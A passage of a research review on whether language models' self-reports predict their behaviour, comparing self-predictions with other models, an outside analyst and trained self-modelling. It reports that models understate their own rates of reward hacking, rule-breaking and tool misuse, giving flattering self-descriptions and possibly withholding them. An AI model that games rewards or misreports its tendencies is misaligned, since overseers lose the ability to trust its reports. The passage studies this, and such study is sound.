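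When the target model is given its own measured rates from other conditions, an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, is given the same record as a control. If the analyst uses the record equally well, the useful information is in the record. The table gives average correlations with the target model's behaviour on conditions the researchers set aside while choosing their prompts.

| Information provided | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
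|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 | – |
| Measured rates in other conditions | .19 | – | – | .28 |
| Exact test questions | .24 | .28 | .35 | – |

Giving the models more information improved their predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When the models were given the exact questions, their predictions about the model itself scored .03 lower than their predictions about AI in general (95% confidence interval, .10 lower to .03 higher). The predictions also reached less than a third of the accuracy that the noise ceilings allowed.

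The analyst could have done better simply because it is a stronger forecaster. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The average correlation was .24 for a model's own record and .25 for the other models' records.

The .35 for other models' answers needs a similar adjustment. It comes from averaging many models' predictions, which cancels some of their individual errors, so it isn't a fair comparison with one model's .24. When the researchers scored one model's answers at a time and left out constant answers, the correlation was .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour.

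The average behaviour of the other models had the highest correlation, .53. This figure is most useful as an estimate of how much of a model's behaviour is shared with other models. A self-report doesn't have to beat it, because the average is based on real measurements from the same conditions.

### Whether the general question removes the self

The original prompts describe the situation in the second person ("you") even when the final question is about AI in general. A model could therefore imagine its own response and report it as typical. The researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that only the final question differed, and tested them on the six smaller models. With a description, the correlation was .07 for questions about the model and .06 for questions about AI in general. With the exact questions, the correlations were .37 and .38. The higher correlations for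 the general question in the table therefore depend on the wording, but asking about the model itself still brought no benefit.

Another test used the difference between a model's answer about "you" and its estimate for AI in general. If the answer about "you" draws on self-knowledge, this difference should be larger in the conditions where the model misbehaves more than other models do. The correlation between the difference in answers and the difference in misbehavior was between −.03 and .05 in four versions of the test.

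A model could still use its own reaction to predict how other models will react. The knowledge evaluation showed some sign of this. When models saw the exact questions and predicted the score of another, named model, their predictions fitted their own behaviour (.28) better than the named model's (.21). So an answer about AI in general can contain some information about the model that gives it. But this result comes from the data used to choose prompts. In that data, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour better than other models' by .17 on the knowledge evaluation and .21 on the tool-misuse evaluation. On the new conditions, those advantages were .03 and −.11.

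### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge where it behaves like every other model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to a model as:

specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, with a correlation of .60 and a ceiling of .90, the specific share is 56%. The specific share was only about 4% for the knowledge evaluation and 10% for reward hacking, in which an exam awards the most points for an answer the model believes is wrong, so failing to find self-knowledge on these two evaluations is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

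The share was highest, up to about 97%, for breaking the airline's rules, but that evaluation is a weak test for other reasons. It has only seven test conditions per model, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers typically correlate at around .4 or −.4. The models also saw only the start of a long interaction, so a poor prediction could reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

The demographic bias evaluation is probably the fairest test because about three-quarters of the variation was specific to a model, it had 33 test conditions, and the models could see everything that defined each condition. With the exact questions, the correlation was .26 whether the question was about the model or about AI in general, and .29 for other models' answers about themselves. But the result covers only seven of the 12 models, because noise ruled out the other five.

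The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with behaviour at .12 (confidence interval .05 to .20). Part of this correlation could come from reading the questions well, since a good general forecast can also contain information that the average lacks. The results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from asking a model about itself in these evaluations than against a small one.

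### The flattering effect of "you"

Asking models about "you" instead of AI in general did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. A preference for low numbers would have lowered their self-predictions on both kinds of evaluation, so this looks more like social desirability. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found a related tendency for models to pair positive attributes with their own names.

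A more flattering answer isn't always less accurate. When given a description of reward hacking, models underestimated their own rate by only 2 points on average, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was about the same size for both questions (25 points and 27 points). Asking about AI in general mainly removed the consistent tendency to guess too low.

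The two questions may also invite different kinds of answer. "Would you lie?" sounds like a request for a policy, such as "never", while "How many AI agents would lie?" calls for an estimate. In the wording tests, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% for AI in general. Naming the bad behaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero once the prompt explained that the term meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

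Models might therefore know their own tendencies and withhold them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say only how many behaviours on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without anyone having to admit to it. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. Withholding explains some of the denials, but the technique did not uncover any self-knowledge.

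### Why fresh items cannot remove a general description

These results fit a kind of parroting that doesn't depend on an item's wording. Suppose a researcher writes a new item about refusing a forbidden refund to a customer who keeps asking. No model has seen the item, but a model that has learned what AI assistants are like can work out what a typical assistant would do and report that it would do the same. Its answer is still parroted, even though the question is new.

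Such answers can also look like stable attitudes. When the researchers repeated their questions, the reliability of the predictions was between .80 and .95. On the demographic bias evaluation, the smaller models' self-reports correlated on average .74 with each other and .35 with each model's own behaviour. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model denied the behaviour in every condition.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this shared description from text about AI assistants, but they did not trace it to any training data. Similar models might also give similar answers because they interpret a situation in the same way.

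The control would be easy to add to a personality questionnaire. A researcher could ask the model how well "Has a forgiving nature" describes a typical AI assistant, then check whether the difference between that rating and the model's self-rating predicts how its behaviour differs from other models'. Matching ratings alone wouldn't show that the model was parroting, because it might really be typical. Contreras's questionnaire for language models would be a good one to use, since it already comes with behavioural ratings of 25 models.

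Larger models did not give clearly better self-reports. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them, the leading models' self-reports were only .02 more accurate than the smaller models', and the confidence interval (−.12 to .17) is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across the 12 models, those that scored higher on the knowledge test tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few models this could be chance. With the exact questions, the correlation almost disappeared (.04), and the leading models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

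### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own tendencies accurately, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to do it. In each training example, the model saw several yes/no questions on a similar topic and had to say how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate.

They then tested a response bias that differs a lot between models: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" rather than "no". Before training, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions on 40 new categories of question correlated at .46 with its measured bias. After training, the correlation was .74 or .93, depending on whether the predictions were compared with its behaviour before or after training. The two figures differ because the training also changed the bias, by .27 on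 average for Llama and .05 for Gemma. A model trained on a record of its behaviour may therefore be describing how it behaved before that training, and training it on a new record could change its behaviour again.

After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias and its behaviour rose from zero to .41. But its behaviour had also become more typical, and therefore easier to predict without asking it, so the gain specific to Gemma was about .29. No version of the training produced consistent improvement across the other evaluations.

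Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the self-prediction training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its average self-report correlation only rose from .18 to .19. They suggest that a model can predict such a feature from the reply it is preparing, but would have to learn separately how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, because no single reply contains that rate.

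Other studies have tested whether such training gives a model any advantage over an outsider in predicting or explaining its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about their own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, though Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage on one task. The explaining model's ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

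### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some studies have found that models' stated preferences do predict their behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice or gave them tasks.

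| Behaviour | Relation to stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | Rank correlations of .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to advise on a donation | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, .57 to .83 |
| Reading questions that earn a recipient money | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
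| Longer tasks with tools | No detectable relation |

The link with advice is very strong, but asking which recipient a model prefers and asking which one a user should support may be little more than two wordings of the same question. The refusals are more informative because the model isn't choosing a favourite, but a controversial recipient could get both low rankings and more refusals. Reading accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients.

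The models completed too few of the longer tasks to rule out a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find that models' persistence in such a task depended on who would receive the donation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured preferences that predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes, but offering those outcomes as rewards did not motivate the models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences estimated from models' answers predicted their choices in games imperfectly, and most consistently for how much money the models would end up with.

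*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' values and found that the rankings predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance. But the rankings were based on how models had replied to users, so they used the models' behaviour, not their self-reports, to predict other behaviour. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values did not reduce refusals overall.

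Slama and colleagues did not test whether one model's stated preferences predict another model's advice. The preferences might well do so, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that they are broadly similar across models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that models' answers on honesty predicted their behaviour even in separate conversations, but it did not compare those answers with answers about AI in general. These studies are good evidence that a model's answers can predict its behaviour, but they don't establish that the answers are specific to that model.

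The type of question may explain why preferences did better than predicted rates. A model asked to choose between two charities can make the choice right there, and it may make the same one when a user asks for advice. But to say how often it gives in to pressure, it has to estimate something it isn't doing at that moment. "Has a forgiving nature" is closer to the second question, because answering it means summarizing many occasions. A researcher interested in forgiveness might learn more by asking the model to choose between two replies to a rude user, but would still need to check whether other models choose the same one.
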